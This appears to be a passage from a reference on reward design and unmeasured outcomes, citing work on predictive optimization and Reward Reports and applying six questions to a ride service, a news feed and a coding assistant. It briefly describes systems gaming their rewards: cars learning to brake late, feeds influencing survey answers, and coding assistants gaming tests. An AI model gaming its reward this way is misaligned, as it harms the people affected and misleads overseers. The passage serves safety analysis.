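| People cannot contest decisions | A Dutch program wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | A cyclist has no way to object to how the cars pass her |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own | The system itself searches for ways to raise its score |

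Wang and colleagues read 387 articles, reports and other sources, found 47 applications and chose eight especially consequential ones. They found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. Partial evidence could be a study of a similar program or their own reasoning. The eight are not a random sample, so the result is a reason to expect these flaws in important applications. It doesn't show that each flaw is serious enough to rule out an application.

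They conclude that developers should have to justify such a program before using it, rather than critics having to prove that it does harm. Their rubric has 27 questions, with two to five on each flaw. They called these programs "presumptively illegitimate" in the 2023 draft. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they drop that phrase and argue that the programs fail on their own terms.

How much justification a developer owes depends on the application. Wang and colleagues ask for more when a government makes the decision, when people have little choice about being subject to it, when the consequences are severe, and when the program assigns burdens, such as detention, rather than opportunities. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs little justification for sending them an advertisement. A program is also easier to defend if every alternative would do serious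 harm.

A passenger who dislikes the ride service's cars can book with a rival, but a cyclist has to share the road with them, and a person who relies on the bus never agreed to be affected by them. The company therefore needs a stronger justification for harming the cyclist or the bus rider than for giving a passenger a slightly unpleasant ride.

### Writing down what the reward leaves out

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose that designers keep a public document about what a system optimizes and update it after release. A Reward Report has six sections, covering the system's basic details, goals, relation to the people and institutions around it, engineering, evaluation and maintenance.

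Several of its questions concern unmeasured outcomes. The designer lists "oversight metrics", which matter for supervising the system but are not in the reward, and explains why she left each one out and why someone must monitor it. She also states when her measurements are valid and so, in practice, when she expects a proxy to fail. In answer to another question, she identifies the effects on its surroundings that the system does not account for.

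Gilbert and colleagues call such effects exogenous feedback and consider them unavoidable in practice. They think chatbots are especially likely to cause them, because chatbots already affect web search, content recommendation and several kinds of writing.

For the ride service, bus ridership could be an oversight metric. In the report, the company would explain that it leaves ridership out of the reward because changes take years to appear. It would also name an update trigger, an event that requires it to reopen the report, such as a 5% fall in ridership or a demand for an audit from a group with the power to make one. A changelog would record what the company changed and why, so that next year's designers could learn which assumptions had failed.

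Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Their questions included which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. These are good questions to settle before release, when nobody yet has a successful product to defend. But their paper gives examples of reports and does not test whether writing one prevents harm. A company could also fill in every section and ignore the answers.

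The long-term goal of *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) is for authorities to certify particular domains for systems of this kind, using standardized reports as part of the evidence. A regulator could then refuse certification where nobody can monitor an important outcome.

### Six questions to ask in order

The following questions are this reference's synthesis of the tests, criteria and evidence from earlier sections. Nobody has tested them as a procedure. They apply to one outcome and one decision at a time, because a company may be able to use reward safely for choosing routes but not for braking.

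1. Can anyone observe the outcome, and in time to change the training? If so, the designer can put the observation into the reward or keep it for audits. Even observations on a small share of rides may be enough, whereas a permanently hidden reward can make the problem unsolvable.

2. Does the outcome compete with what is rewarded? The designer should look for the cheapest way to raise the score by making the outcome worse. If she finds none, and the outcome tends to improve along with the score, an incomplete reward may do no harm.

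3. Would the link between proxy and outcome survive a change in behavior? Wang and colleagues describe a program that learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. Doctors had been sending those patients to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home sooner would have removed the reason for their good results.

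4. How bad is the worst case, and can anyone reverse it? A small or reversible loss allows the designer to try the reward and learn from the result. The time before anyone notices matters too, because a reversible harm can become permanent if it continues for long enough.

5. Will someone audit the outcome independently? The auditor should not gain from a good result and should use a measurement that never enters the reward. She also needs the power to stop the system.

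6. Would another learning signal do better? Recordings of skilled people are one option, though the system will copy their faults. The comparison should include leaving the decision to people or to a simple rule. Wang and colleagues suggest, for instance, a lottery among qualified applicants when nobody can predict who will do best.

One bad answer is rarely enough reason to reject reward. For example, using reward may be safe even when an unmeasured outcome competes with it, if an auditor can catch the damage within a week. The designer should not use reward for a decision when an unmeasured outcome competes with it, no proxy for that outcome would remain reliable, the harm could be severe or permanent, and nobody would notice in time. If she doesn't know an answer and the stakes are high, she should treat it as a bad one. This follows Wang and colleagues, who put the burden of proof on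 the developer.

### The questions applied to three systems

The ride service needs two columns because its passengers' calm and the town's buses get different answers.

| Question | Ride service: calm passengers | Ride service: the town's buses | News feed: satisfied readers | Coding assistant: maintainable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable in time? | Yes, on some rides | No | Yes, through surveys | Mostly, at review |
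| Competes with the reward? | Yes, with speed | Yes, with bookings | Yes, for political posts | Little sign of it so far |
| Would the proxy's link survive? | Not for smoothness | No known proxy | Not for engagement | Only partly for tests |
| Worst case | Distress, which retraining can stop | Loss of a service that is hard to rebuild | Unclear over many years | Faulty code, usually reversible |
| Independent audit? | Possible | Possible, but too late | Possible, given access | Already routine |
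| Better signal? | Careful drivers | People setting fares | Readers' stated wishes | Reviewers' judgments, as an addition |
| Verdict | Reward for routes, not for braking | No reward for setting fares | Reward, but not for engagement alone | Reward, with review before merging |

The company should train the braking on recordings of careful drivers. Interviews could reveal whether passengers are calm, but they would cover too few rides to guide every braking decision, and a car rewarded for the smoothness reading could learn to brake late. The choice of route affects passengers' calm much less, and the company can measure how long each route takes, so a reward is reasonable there. A reward could become reasonable for braking too if the company interviewed passengers on one ride in ten, because it could use most of the answers as the reward and give the rest to an auditor.

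The threat to the buses comes from fares more than from driving. Suppose the company trains a pricing program and rewards it for bookings. Every passenger who switches from the bus to the company raises the program's score, but the harm to the bus service becomes clear only after about three years, when the town may already have closed the depot. People should set the fares instead, with the town involved and using the best forecast they can get.

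The town could also change the answer to the fourth question by guaranteeing the depot's funding for five years. The loss of passengers would then be reversible, and a limited trial of the pricing program would be easier to justify.

A company that runs a news feed can get better evidence. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, readers slightly preferred the engagement algorithm's choices overall but liked its political tweets less than those in a chronological feed. Engagement is therefore a poor reward on its own, but the company can ask readers what they want to see and train on the answers. It should also run a separate survey that it doesn't train on, because an algorithm that learns from answers may learn to influence them. Readers should be able to switch to a chronological feed, which would reduce the company's power over them.

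This verdict covers satisfaction, not the feed's effect on politics over ten years. No survey taken this month can measure that effect, and the short-term evidence is mixed. The company could give outside researchers access and agree in advance which findings would make it change the reward.

Automated tests are an incomplete reward for a coding assistant, but in an ordinary project maintainers can make up for some of what the tests miss, because they read the code before merging it and can usually undo a change later. There is also little sign yet that raising test scores makes code quality worse.

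The verdict depends on maintainers actually reviewing the changes. If an assistant submits 200 changes a day and the maintainers can read 20, nobody checks the other 180. Review also covers only the finished code, so it can miss damage that an agent with access to other systems might do while it works. If the code controls an energy grid, a fault could cause a blackout before anyone reverses the change. In those settings a designer should not rely on tests and ordinary review, and may have to keep people in charge of each change.

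### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

All these checks require someone to have named the outcome first. If nobody has thought of an outcome, the designer can't write a pair of rides that differ only in that outcome, and it won't appear in X₀ or in the list of oversight metrics. A system can therefore pass every check and still do harm that nobody was looking for.

Asking more people helps to some extent. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that grants teenagers driving licenses based on their predicted risk of an accident. They foresee that families would move to richer neighborhoods to improve their scores, that those who passed would drive less carefully, and that other teenagers would bully those who failed. An engineer trying to predict accidents might have missed all three. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* similarly expects civil society groups to be better placed to notice effects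 on particular parts of the population.

A company could also run its service in some towns and not in others, then compare the towns on many measures that it has no reason to connect with its cars. This could reveal an unexpected effect, but it would also produce false alarms. If the company compares 100 unrelated measures and flags any difference that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, it should expect about five false alarms even if the cars have no effect. The company would also miss any effect that nobody records or that appears after the trial ends.

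Some precautions work even when nobody has identified the outcome they guard against. A company can start with a small fleet, expand slowly and avoid steps that it can't undo. A limit of 50 cars for the first three years would reduce the harm to the bus route even if nobody at the company had thought about buses.
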